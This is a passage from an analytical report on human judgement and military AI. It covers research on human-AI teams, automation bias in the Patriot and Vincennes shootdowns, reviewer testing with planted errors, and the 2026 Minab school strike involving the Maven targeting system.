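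87.3 + (12.1 × 0.48) ≈ 93.1

viable plans, fewer than the tool produced alone. But if the officer simply discards the rejected plans, 87.3 / 87.9, or 99.3 per cent, of those remaining are viable. Software that offers hundreds of plans makes discarding a dozen cheap, so an officer can add value by screening plans even if they would be worse at writing them.

The 2024 results mostly concern older kinds of AI that classified or predicted things. In October 2026 the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) published a successor in *AutoAnalysis* covering only generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35. The pattern therefore held despite a large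 change in the technology. Another paper, *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (2026), also describes teams that beat their best member as rare.

The newer estimate has its own weaknesses. Only 54 experiments tested the AI alone, and leaving out the unusual ones reduces the loss to 0.20. The researchers checked their agents' work on samples of just 30 papers at each stage. They also included only peer-reviewed experiments, which tend to involve older models.

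The successor's most useful addition for planners is its evidence on giving people and AI separate parts of a task. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that did this, too few to support a conclusion. In the newer data, dividing the work is associated with better team results, relative both to people alone and to whichever of people or AI does better alone. The experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways, so the division may not explain the better results. But the association supports letting software work out ranges, fuel and timing while officers set the aim and choose the plan, instead of having both make the whole decision and reconciling their answers.

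Neither meta-analysis shows that an armed force should remove people whenever software scores higher. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that it makes sense to compare people using software with people working alone where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. That comparison is the relevant one if a commander must decide on an attack anyway. On average, software helped people in these experiments.

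### What the software leaves to judge

Even if a tool's plans were always viable, meaning only that they could work, someone would still have to choose between them. In the case of the drifting navy ship, the choice would depend on whether the aim was to save the crew, save the ship or keep its secret equipment from an enemy. A plan to fly the crew off and sink the ship would save the crew and keep the equipment from the enemy, but it would lose the ship.

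Once the commander has settled on saving the ship, there is the question of risk. Suppose plan A has a 95 per cent chance of saving it, but a 10 per cent chance of losing the crew of an escorting aircraft. Plan B has an 85 per cent chance of saving the ship and a 1 per cent chance of losing the aircrew. Let S be the harm of losing the ship and C the harm of losing the aircrew. Plan A has the lower expected harm only if

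0.05S + 0.10C < 0.15S + 0.01C,

which means S > 0.9C. With 200 sailors aboard, most commanders would choose plan A. If a helicopter has already taken them off, many would choose plan B. The software may not know about the helicopter, in which case it would rank the plans for a ship full of people. As with the cloud, an officer who has heard the news can correct this, but only if the display shows what the ranking assumed.

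Machines can also produce more options than an officer can review. The 6,000 solutions for 20 problems come to about 300 each, and an officer might look at the first ten. Collins reports that the DASH 2 tools ranked their recommendations by the situation and the commander's intent. The people who turned that intent into a ranking therefore did some of the judging. If the top ten are small variations on one plan, the officer may never see a different one. It would be more useful to show a few plans that sacrifice different things, such as time, aircraft or secrecy, even if some of them rank lower.

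Software may also come to do more of the work that precedes a plan. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty language models on mission analysis, in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the models' briefs. The best model met 62 per cent of the requirements. In the main comparison, models met 58 per cent of the requirements when a single document stated the answer, but only 33 per cent when they had to infer it. They did worst at identifying what information the commander would need before deciding, meeting 31 per cent of those requirements.

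In one scenario, US forces are protecting civilians in Cuba, and the commander's approach is to weaken the government's hold on power by doing so. A model's brief listed the government's weaknesses and separately called for releasing evidence of killings, but never explained how protecting civilians would loosen the government's hold. About six in ten failures were omissions like this one. A reviewer is less likely to notice a missing argument than a visible error, such as the choice of an infrared weapon that doesn't suit the weather.

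The benchmark has no human scores, because a planning team needs a week or more to write one brief. It therefore shows where models are weaker, but not whether people do better. A tired staff might leave out as much as the models do. The grader was another model, although it agreed with four expert planners about as well as they agreed with one another.

Ohlund compares the software to a staff officer who prepares options for a general. Battle managers have no authority to order an attack in space or cyberspace, but they can prepare options for someone who does. How well the general chooses will depend partly on how people use the time the software saves. The captain's team in MASH used it to finish more taskings, at about ten minutes each instead of nearly an hour. A commander could instead ask for fewer plans and use some of that time to check whether anyone is still on the ship.

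## When do people rely on machines wrongly, and what helps?

Having time to check a machine's advice helps only if people can tell when to doubt it. Psychologists distinguish automation bias, which is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, from algorithm aversion, which is rejecting output that is accurate enough to rely on. A person with automation bias may act on a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or miss a danger because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission).

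Writers often cite two air-defence disasters as military examples of relying on machines too much or too little. In 2003 Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft after their system misidentified them. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner although their radar data were accurate. The official inquiries support part of this contrast, but they also show that much of the trouble came from training, communications and display layout.

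### The Patriot shootdowns

Early on 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both of the aircraft's crew. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at it. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They sent the aircraft an electronic challenge, called identification friend or foe (IFF), received no reply, and then fired, as their rules for self-defence allowed.

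The symbol on the screen was wrong for several reasons. The Patriot computer recognised missiles partly by their flight path, using criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado met those criteria when it began its descent towards base. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that its crew could not detect. The battery could check one type of IFF code, but it had not loaded the codes for another type that every coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of who else was flying.

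The crew trusted a display that was wrong, but the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training concentrated on generic threats, not on the weapons Iraq had or on recognising false alarms. Waiting is hard for people who believe a missile is about to hit them, but the British board of inquiry thought that if the crew had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

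The Army had reasons to teach more caution. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), it acknowledged that too small a share of aircraft had been positively identified in earlier exercises and tests in the region. It recommended operating the Patriot manually and avoiding "autonomous fire units". By "autonomous" it probably meant working without the normal links to headquarters, as the British report does. The Patriot also has an automatic mode, as the psychologist John Hawley explained for CNAS (2017). But people decided to fire at the Tornado, so having a human in the loop did not prevent the shootdown.

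Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the invasion, as well as the Tornado and an American fighter, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. Two friendly aircraft out of eleven targets is 18 per cent, which matches the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's figure for the share of engagements that were friendly fire. That rate would be a poor guide to how far the crew should have trusted this symbol, because the successes were all against ballistic missiles. A system can be very good at recognising those and much worse at telling an anti-radiation missile from a fighter.

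SpaceNews reports that a Pentagon advisory panel later concluded that the Patriot had too much autonomy and that troops should have played a greater role in choosing targets. A greater role would have helped only if the troops also had better information, because a more active crew with the same screen, the same missing codes and one minute to decide might still have fired.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

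On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The airliner had taken off 27 minutes late from an airfield that military aircraft also used, and it did not answer the ship's radio warnings. The captain, Will Rogers, learned of a possible air threat about four minutes before he fired, and had less than a minute to make the final decision.

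The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked the airliner accurately, according to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). But when the aircraft was between 15 and 12 nautical miles away, a crew member began reporting that it was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed this on without checking the console directly in front of him. The airliner was above 13,000 feet and still climbing when Rogers gave the order to fire, 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

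Navy doctors suggested that the crew member's mistake was "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack reject information that doesn't fit that expectation. The crew had reason to expect one because intelligence had warned of a possible attack over the 4 July weekend, and another operator had already announced that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter.

The official inquiry doesn't support the account in *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which presents the disaster as a case of algorithm aversion. In that account, Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew rejected the identification. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry's report that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, which was "still a matter for human judgment".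 The crew ignored accurate altitude data, but they did not overrule a machine that had labelled the aircraft civilian.

They also trusted one electronic reading too readily. The F-14 label came from a military IFF code that the equipment picked up early in the flight and never received again. The airliner was not transmitting that code. The operator had left the equipment set to the area around the airport, so it may have picked up the code from a military aircraft on the ground there.

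Another account of the false report of a descent partly blames the system. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the Aegis computer had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one, 4474, to a US Navy jet. Rogers asked about 4474 and was told that it was descending, which was true of the jet. Both explanations may be partly right, since the crew member reported the descent several times. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal, but Crowe doubted that it was decisive.

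The clearest example of misplaced trust in Aegis comes from a nearby ship, the USS Sides. Its captain saw on radar that the aircraft was climbing, had detected no signals typical of an F-14, and correctly judged that it was an airliner. He didn't report this because he assumed that the Vincennes, which had Aegis, had a better picture.

| | **Patriot and the Tornado** | **Vincennes and Iran Air 655** |
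|---|---|---|
| **What the system showed** | An anti-radiation missile approaching, with no IFF reply | A climbing aircraft of no stated type, and one stray military IFF reading |
| **What the crew believed** | The same | An F-14 descending to attack |
| **Time for the decision** | About one minute | Less than one minute |
| **What might have corrected them** | Waiting, or a fuller picture from headquarters | The altitude on their own consoles, or a call from the Sides |

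These cases need different remedies. Telling crews to trust their displays less might have saved the Tornado, but the same advice could have made the Vincennes crew even less likely to use the altitude data.

### When following the machine is right

A person who follows a machine and turns out to be wrong has not necessarily relied on it too much. Suppose a machine and an officer each classify aircraft as friendly or hostile. The machine is right 90 per cent of the time and the officer 80 per cent, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 aircraft, the results are on average:

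| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Officer right** | 72 | 8 |
| **Officer wrong** | 18 | 2 |

The officer and the machine disagree about 26 of the 100 aircraft. The machine is right about 18 of those (69 per cent) and the officer about the other 8. An officer who always defers to the machine gets 90 of the 100 right, one who always overrules it gets 80, and one who tosses a coin whenever they disagree gets 85. An officer who could always tell which disagreements the machine had got wrong would get 98, missing only the two aircraft that both get wrong.

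So the officer adds accuracy only by telling the disagreements apart. Let c be the share of the machine's 8 errors that the officer correctly overrules, and f the share of its 18 right answers that the officer wrongly overrules. The number of correct answers is then

90 + 8c − 18f.

An officer gets more than 90 aircraft right only if the share of the machine's errors they overrule is more than 2.25 times the share of its right answers they overrule. An officer who overrules 60 per cent of the errors and 20 per cent of the right answers gets 91.2 aircraft right. One who overrules the machine half the time, without being able to tell its errors from its right answers, would do better to defer to it.

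The calculation also shows why it matters whether the officer's errors are independent of the machine's. Suppose bad weather misleads both, so that the officer is wrong about the same 10 aircraft as the machine, plus another 10. They now disagree only about those other 10, and the machine is right about all of them. Even an officer who handled disagreements perfectly could not improve on the machine's 90 per cent. Someone who looks only at the machine's display is likely to be in this position, because anything missing from the display will mislead them too.

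Accuracy also counts both kinds of error equally, though in war they are seldom equally bad. If the ship fires only when both the machine and the officer classify an aircraft as hostile, it will fire at 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 per cent of friendly aircraft, instead of the 10 per cent it would fire at if it relied on the machine alone. But it will hold fire against 28 per cent of hostile aircraft. A second opinion can therefore protect friendly aircraft even when the officer is bad at judging who is right when the two disagree, provided the commander is willing to let more attackers through.

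### Nine countries and an aircraft puzzle

Researchers can rarely tell from a real engagement how a crew would have decided without the machine, so they have set up artificial ones. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to decide.

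After each answer, most participants received advice from an adviser that the researchers described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong. Participants could then keep or change their answer, except in control rounds, where they received no advice and could not change it.

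People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. In a two-way choice, random advice contradicts about half of first answers, so people probably switched in a little under half of the disagreements. They switched most often when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst. When the adviser was still in testing, they switched more often for the AI than for the human, perhaps because they thought even an unfinished machine would be better than a human analyst at the same stage.

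The main finding was that people's chance of switching their answer after AI advice rose and then fell as they knew more about AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. The predicted chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the lowest scores, peaked at 25 per cent as scores rose, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the highest. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident about it.

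The pattern is plausible, but switching is not the same as automation bias. These figures combine switches from a wrong answer to a right one, which are good uses of the advice, with switches to a wrong answer. The top end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 participants got full marks on both knowledge questions. The average score was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### The West Point study

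In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

In this version, participants compared three features of each aircraft: wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. They could see enough to work out the answer in the five easier rounds, but in the five harder ones a feature was entirely hidden, so they might have no way to check the advice.

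The cadets switched a little over half as often as the civilians in both sets of figures the paper gives. The switching rates are 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians in the summary tables, but 6.5 and 11.6 per cent in the text. The paper does not explain the difference between the two sets.

The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when it had been extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it had not. Civilians switched at almost the same rate in both conditions, 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. The difference among the cadets is good evidence that they were using a sensible cue, even though the tested adviser was no more accurate in this experiment. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group.

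To measure automation bias more directly, the researchers counted how often people in the easier rounds followed AI advice to switch to a wrong answer. Cadets did so in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 per cent) and civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9 per cent). Those totals include trials in which the AI was right, so this mistake was impossible. In trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for factors such as age, sex and knowledge of AI.

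The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The cadets still did better after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of how well a person can recognise aircraft.

The study found no difference in algorithm aversion between cadets (44.4 per cent) and civilians (45.1 per cent). These figures look too high to count only rejections of correct advice. The cadets' 516 trials are close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, and the advice was right in about half of them, or roughly 258. If all 229 cases counted as aversion were rejections of correct advice, cadets would have rejected it nearly nine times in ten. The count more likely includes people who had already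 given the right answer and so had nothing to change.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the cadets' better results, though they say they cannot prove it. Their analysis offers only limited support for the role of AI experience. The cadets scored higher on the index of AI background, but in the model that index did not predict who would follow wrong advice. West Point may also select people who are careful or good at spotting shapes, or cadets may try harder at a military task.

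The groups also differed in other ways. The researchers surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. The cadets were 72 per cent male and the civilians 43 per cent, and the civilians came from nine countries. A cadet taking a 12-minute survey is also not in the same position as an officer who has been awake for twenty hours. The experiment could not test errors of omission, because participants never had to notice something that the machine had missed. It does show that cadets do not inevitably follow a machine's mistakes, at least when they can check the answer and are not under fire.

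### Random advice on whether to kill

People deferred to the machine much more often in an experiment that made the answer harder to check. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight aerial images in succession, each for 0.65 seconds and marked as containing either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants said from memory which it contained, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

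The robot's advice was random: it disagreed with the participant half the time, regardless of who was right. When it introduced itself, it said it could make mistakes, but participants never learned whether any of their answers were correct.

| | **Laboratory experiment** | **Online experiment** |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 135 | 423 |
| **First answers that were right** | 72.1% | 65.0% |
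| **Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed** | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| **Accuracy after the robot disagreed** | 53.8% | 41.3% |

People changed their decision about whether to fire in more than 60 per cent of cases where a robot disagreed with them. Those who changed their decision had been less confident in their first answer, and those who thought the robot was intelligent were more likely to follow it. The robot's appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, participants reversed their decisions 67.9 per cent of the time with a talking humanoid and 65.1 per cent of the time with a plain machine that showed its advice in a text box.

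Holbrook and colleagues call this a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI. Their results show how much damage bad advice can do, but it is less clear that the participants were unreasonable. They were unsure of their own memories and had no evidence that the robot was guessing. If it had been right 90 per cent of the time, as they might have assumed, following it would have been sensible. The one faint clue was that the robot disagreed with them six times in twelve, when a robot that accurate would have disagreed with a typical participant in the laboratory about four times.

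The lack of feedback is realistic, because a drone crew may never find out whom a strike killed. Without that feedback, experience alone will not teach people how far to trust the machine, so an armed force has to measure the machine's accuracy separately and tell them.

People may be warier of a machine that gives moral advice than of one that identifies a target. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, participants often doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Some agreed with the machine's recommendation but gave their own reasons for it. Being wary of moral advice offers little protection if the same people accept the machine's assessment that a building contains only enemy soldiers, since their moral decision depends on whether that is true.

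### Training, displays and a first opinion

The Patriot crew had been fully trained but had not learned how to recognise a false alarm. Better training would include realistic cases in which the machine is wrong, cases in which it is right but looks wrong, and enough feedback for people to learn the difference. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. Crews who have seen the system succeed hundreds of times therefore need practice with failures most of all.

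Practice can also teach people a machine's mistakes. In the experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI continued to make its mistakes after the researchers took it away. Trainees who use faulty software without being told the right answers may learn to misidentify the same targets as the software, and their second opinion would then be of no use in catching those errors. Puscas notes that when systems keep learning after they enter service, operators need new training to keep their understanding of the machine up to date.

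Displays can help by showing how uncertain a conclusion is and where it came from. The Vincennes crew might have questioned the F-14 label if a display had noted that the military code had appeared only once and that the equipment was still set to the airport. The ship's large shared screens could not show altitude in real time, so officers had to look for it on smaller consoles. Crowe recommended showing on the large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Patriot crew might have benefited from knowing that the missile symbol was based on very broad criteria and that one set of friendly codes was missing.

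These suggestions are sensible readings of accidents, but the accidents cannot show that the changes would have worked. The West Point results give some experimental support, since cadets relied less on an adviser that was still in testing. The young civilians hardly reacted to the same information, so a display that helps one group may do little for another. An accuracy figure such as "90 per cent" is also of limited use if it averages easy and hard cases, because the officer needs to know how often the machine is right about cases like the present one.

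Another remedy is to have people form a judgement before they see the machine's. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring people to deliberate first, or giving advice only when they ask for it. They cite a study of meal planning in which similar measures reduced over-reliance.

Their own experiments show that answering first is not enough to stop people from deferring to a machine. Participants always answered before hearing the robot, and most still changed their answers when it disagreed. Participants in the aircraft experiments also answered first. None of these studies compared people who answered first with people who saw the advice at once, so answering first might still have helped somewhat. It is likely to help more if people also write down their evidence, because they can then consider whether the machine has detected something they missed. In an emergency, there may be time for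 only a word or two.

A first opinion can also alert the rest of the team to a disagreement. The captain of the Sides independently formed a correct opinion, but it did no good because he kept it to himself. A rule that ships must report conflicting identifications, even when another ship has a better radar, would address that failure more directly than a new display.

An explanation can help people catch a machine's mistake. An officer who sees that the software labelled a lorry as a launcher because of its long, straight load can look again and see that the load is pipes. But an explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. According to the review, the most effective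 designs encourage people to think critically about the output and verify it independently. An explanation should therefore direct the officer to something they can check, such as the original image or a second sensor.

### Humans as handlers

The philosopher Nathan Wood thinks these technical measures leave out familiarity. He compares AI users with dog handlers, and argues that soldiers who will use an AI system should join its training, as handlers do with their dogs, see what data it learns from, and try to trick or "break" it. They should then go into the field with it, help diagnose its failures afterwards, and have a say in how developers retrain it.

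Wood gives the example of two Labradors that have both learned to fetch. A hunting dog will rush straight at the object, while a guide dog will look after its owner on the way. Someone who knows only that both dogs can fetch would not expect the difference. Two targeting systems with the same test score could differ in a similar way if one tends to hold back in doubtful cases and the other does not, and an operator who had trained with both would know this.

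In Wood's scheme, the handler also has a duty to refuse. An officer may order a handler to use the system, but the handler must judge whether that would be lawful and safe in the circumstances, and stop the strike if not. This gives the person who knows the machine's weaknesses the authority to act on them, which the officer with eight radar tracks and a veto did not really have.

Some differences between dogs and software weaken the case for the proposal. A dog's mistake affects one patrol, but the same error can spread through every drone on a network. Fear or excitement may make a dog misbehave, and its handler can learn to see the signs, whereas software may fail without any sign because an enemy has tampered with its training data. A software update can also change the system overnight and make its handler's experience out of date.

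Wood also worries that soldiers might become too attached to their machines. He cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. Handlers need to know a system well enough to predict its mistakes, but they also have to be willing to lose it.

Wood argues for the proposal by analogy and offers no experiment showing that handlers catch more errors than ordinary users. The proposal depends on familiarity giving people reliable "gut feelings" about when a system is about to fail. This is most likely when people often learn whether those feelings were right, as dog handlers do in training. Holbrook's participants could have worked with their robot for years without learning that it was guessing. Wood's insistence that handlers take part in training and repairs partly addresses this problem, because someone usually knows the right answer at those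 stages.

### Testing the check with planted errors

Armed forces can find out whether any of these remedies works by planting errors. Testers take a set of recommendations whose correct answers they know, put mistakes into some of them, and count how many the reviewers catch. Suppose they plant 60 errors among 600 target recommendations in an exercise and the officers catch 45. The catch rate is

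45 / 60 = 75 per cent.

With only 60 errors, some of this result will be luck. The Wilson interval, a standard method, gives a 95 per cent range of about 63 to 84 per cent. If the officers had caught 180 out of 240 errors, the rate would still be 75 per cent, but the range would narrow to about 69 to 80. These ranges assume that each catch is independent of the others. If five officers each reviewed twelve of the errors, and one was much less alert than the rest, the true uncertainty would be greater.

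The test must also count how many good recommendations the officers reject, since someone who rejects everything will catch every error. Suppose they wrongly reject 54 of the 540 good ones, or 10 per cent. If each decision is a choice between two labels, and rejecting the machine's label means choosing the other, the final accuracy is

(0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.75) = 88.5 per cent.

The machine alone was 90 per cent accurate. Officers who catch three-quarters of its errors still make the results slightly less accurate, because they also reject too many good recommendations. If they wrongly rejected only 5 per cent of the good recommendations, accuracy would rise to 93 per cent. But if a rejection means holding fire or taking another look, a commander may be willing to delay 54 lawful strikes to prevent 45 mistaken ones.

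An overall catch rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the 60 errors consist of 15 wrong locations, 15 out-of-date images, 15 friendly vehicles labelled as hostile and 15 civilian vehicles labelled as military. Officers who caught every error except the mislabelled civilian vehicles would score 75 per cent but fail to protect civilians from that mistake. Testers should report the catch rate for each kind of error separately. They should also leave some real threats unmarked, to find out whether people notice what the machine has missed.

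The planted errors have to resemble the machine's real ones. A tank in the middle of a lake would be so easy to catch that it would prove little. Past failures would provide better examples, such as a plan that ignores cloud or a missile symbol for what could also be a descending aircraft. Testers can only plant mistakes they have thought of, so a good score is weak evidence that people would catch a new kind of failure.

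Reviewers may also look harder when they know they are being tested, or when one recommendation in ten is wrong. If the real system makes only one error in a thousand recommendations, they may have stopped looking by the time one appears. An armed force could reduce this problem by planting occasional errors in ordinary work, with a safeguard to stop any planted target from reaching a weapon. The reviewers should have their usual workload and time limits, since an officer who catches 75 per cent of errors with five minutes per recommendation may catch far fewer with 15 seconds.

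The force could test a remedy by randomly assigning officers to two groups and giving both machine advice with the same planted errors. One group might see the advice immediately, and the other only after recording a first judgement. If the second group caught more errors without rejecting many more good recommendations, the extra step would be worth the time. The force could use the same method to test whether handlers do better than officers who are new to the system.

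## What happens to judgement when software proposes targets?

Testers who plant errors in an exercise know which recommendations are wrong, but in a war people usually find out only after a strike. They then have to reconstruct who judged what from records and witnesses. The United States and Israel have both used software to propose targets on a large scale. The public record of a February 2026 strike on a school in southern Iran is unusually detailed, although the US military has not released its own findings.

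### From sensor data to a commander's approval

US forces use the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir built and which takes its name from Project Maven. The version they used against Iran also ran Claude, a language model from Anthropic. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) and Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describe most of the process:

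1. Maven combines data from surveillance, other sensors, logistics and intelligence reports on one dashboard.
2. It suggests targets and gives the coordinates of each.
3. It ranks the targets by importance and helps staff choose weapons.
4. Staff nominate targets, and legal advisers review them.
5. A commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, approves the strike.
6. After the strike, AI tools help to evaluate the result.

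Legal review and a commander's approval predate the software and apply to every target, including those Maven suggests. Maven mainly changes how many targets reach the reviewers and how fast. In March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, demonstrated how it moves a possible target into a "workflow" for leaders to consider. Staff previously needed eight or nine systems for this, according to ABC 17 News. They can now plan a strike by clicking and dragging in a single program. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says this reduces hours or days of work to minutes.

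As with the ranked plans in the Air Force's experiments, the order of the list already reflects some judgement. A building near the top will probably be assigned a weapon before anyone has thought hard about the buildings near the bottom.

According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy in recognising objects at roughly 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. These figures are old and may be a poor guide to the current version.

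The best-known claim for Maven is that about 20 people using it matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Kahn and colleagues report this of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps and credit it to a 2024 report by Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University. The comparison predates the Iran war, so it does not show how well 20 people would cope with a campaign of that size. "Comparable" performance also does not show how often either group picked the wrong target. Some of the reduction in staff may come from twenty years of improvements to networks, which would have helped a cell without AI too.

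If the claim is right, each target also gets far less human attention. Suppose each group handles 100 targets in an eight-hour shift. The 2,000 people would have 160 working hours for each target, and the 20 would have 1.6. Much of the difference was presumably time spent copying data from one system to another, which is no loss, but some of it may have been time spent checking targets a second time.

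### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The bombing had begun that morning, and the school was calling parents to fetch their children. One father, whose sons aged seven and eight both died in the attack, told the Washington Post that he was waiting for them at the front door when the first missile struck.

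Reports differ on how many people the strike killed. Al-Monitor (2026), citing Iranian state media, lists 155 dead: 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and one other adult. In a July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen also cites Iranian state media, but for a toll of 168 children and 14 adults. In a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), US senators put the toll at at least 175 people, including about 120 children. They wrote that this would make the strike the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

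The school building was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images show a wall between the two from 2015, separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several more times without correcting its database entry.

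That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement is years late. Each site has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. In this case, that was probably either the Defense Intelligence Agency or the intelligence staff of Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East. People briefed on the military's inquiry told the New York Times (2026) that officers at Central Command then created the strike coordinates from the agency's outdated data.

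Sources do not quite agree on what the officers thought they were hitting. One official told The Intercept (2026) that the officers mistook the school for part of the base next door. One source told the Washington Post that the building was on the list as a factory, and another knew of an arms depot nearby.

### The warnings

CNN reported in July that, according to three sources, senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date, which would make this more than a clerical failure. Two said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

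If this is right, someone did exercise judgement, but badly. Suppose a list has 1,000 sites that nobody has checked for seven years, and that each year one site in a thousand turns to civilian use. About seven of the sites will now be civilian. A commander who waives the check for the whole list accepts all seven mistakes in one decision. If a fresh look takes half an hour per site, 50 analysts could recheck the list in ten hours. These numbers are invented, and the real work may be slower, but the United States and Israel chose the date the war began, so the time pressure on targets for the first morning came at least partly from their own plans.

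US doctrine also includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check that the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is still unclear whether anyone requested vetting. Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, the legal duty most directly at issue.

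### What the software did

Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain* complains that, within days, coverage of the strike focused on whether Claude had picked the school. There is no public evidence that it did. The Washington Post reports that Maven identified, located and ranked targets for the campaign, but a former senior defence official told the paper that the United States had been drawing up Iranian targets for decades and that he would be surprised if this building was not already on a list. Semafor's sources blame people, not AI, and point out that reviewers with only the old information had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

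The mistake probably came from the target entry, which was wrong before Maven existed. US target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes ten or 20 years old. But the software could still have contributed indirectly, because planners can draw up strikes with Maven much faster than analysts can recheck the sites. People familiar with the vetting process told the Post that older targets may have missed an updated check because of the campaign's speed and scale. With a slower system, the school might not have been hit on the first day because nobody would have got to it yet.

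The retired general David Deptula told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. By every public account, Maven was supporting it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Humans appear to have made the final decision at Minab too, so their having the final say is a poor guarantee.

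### What investigators found

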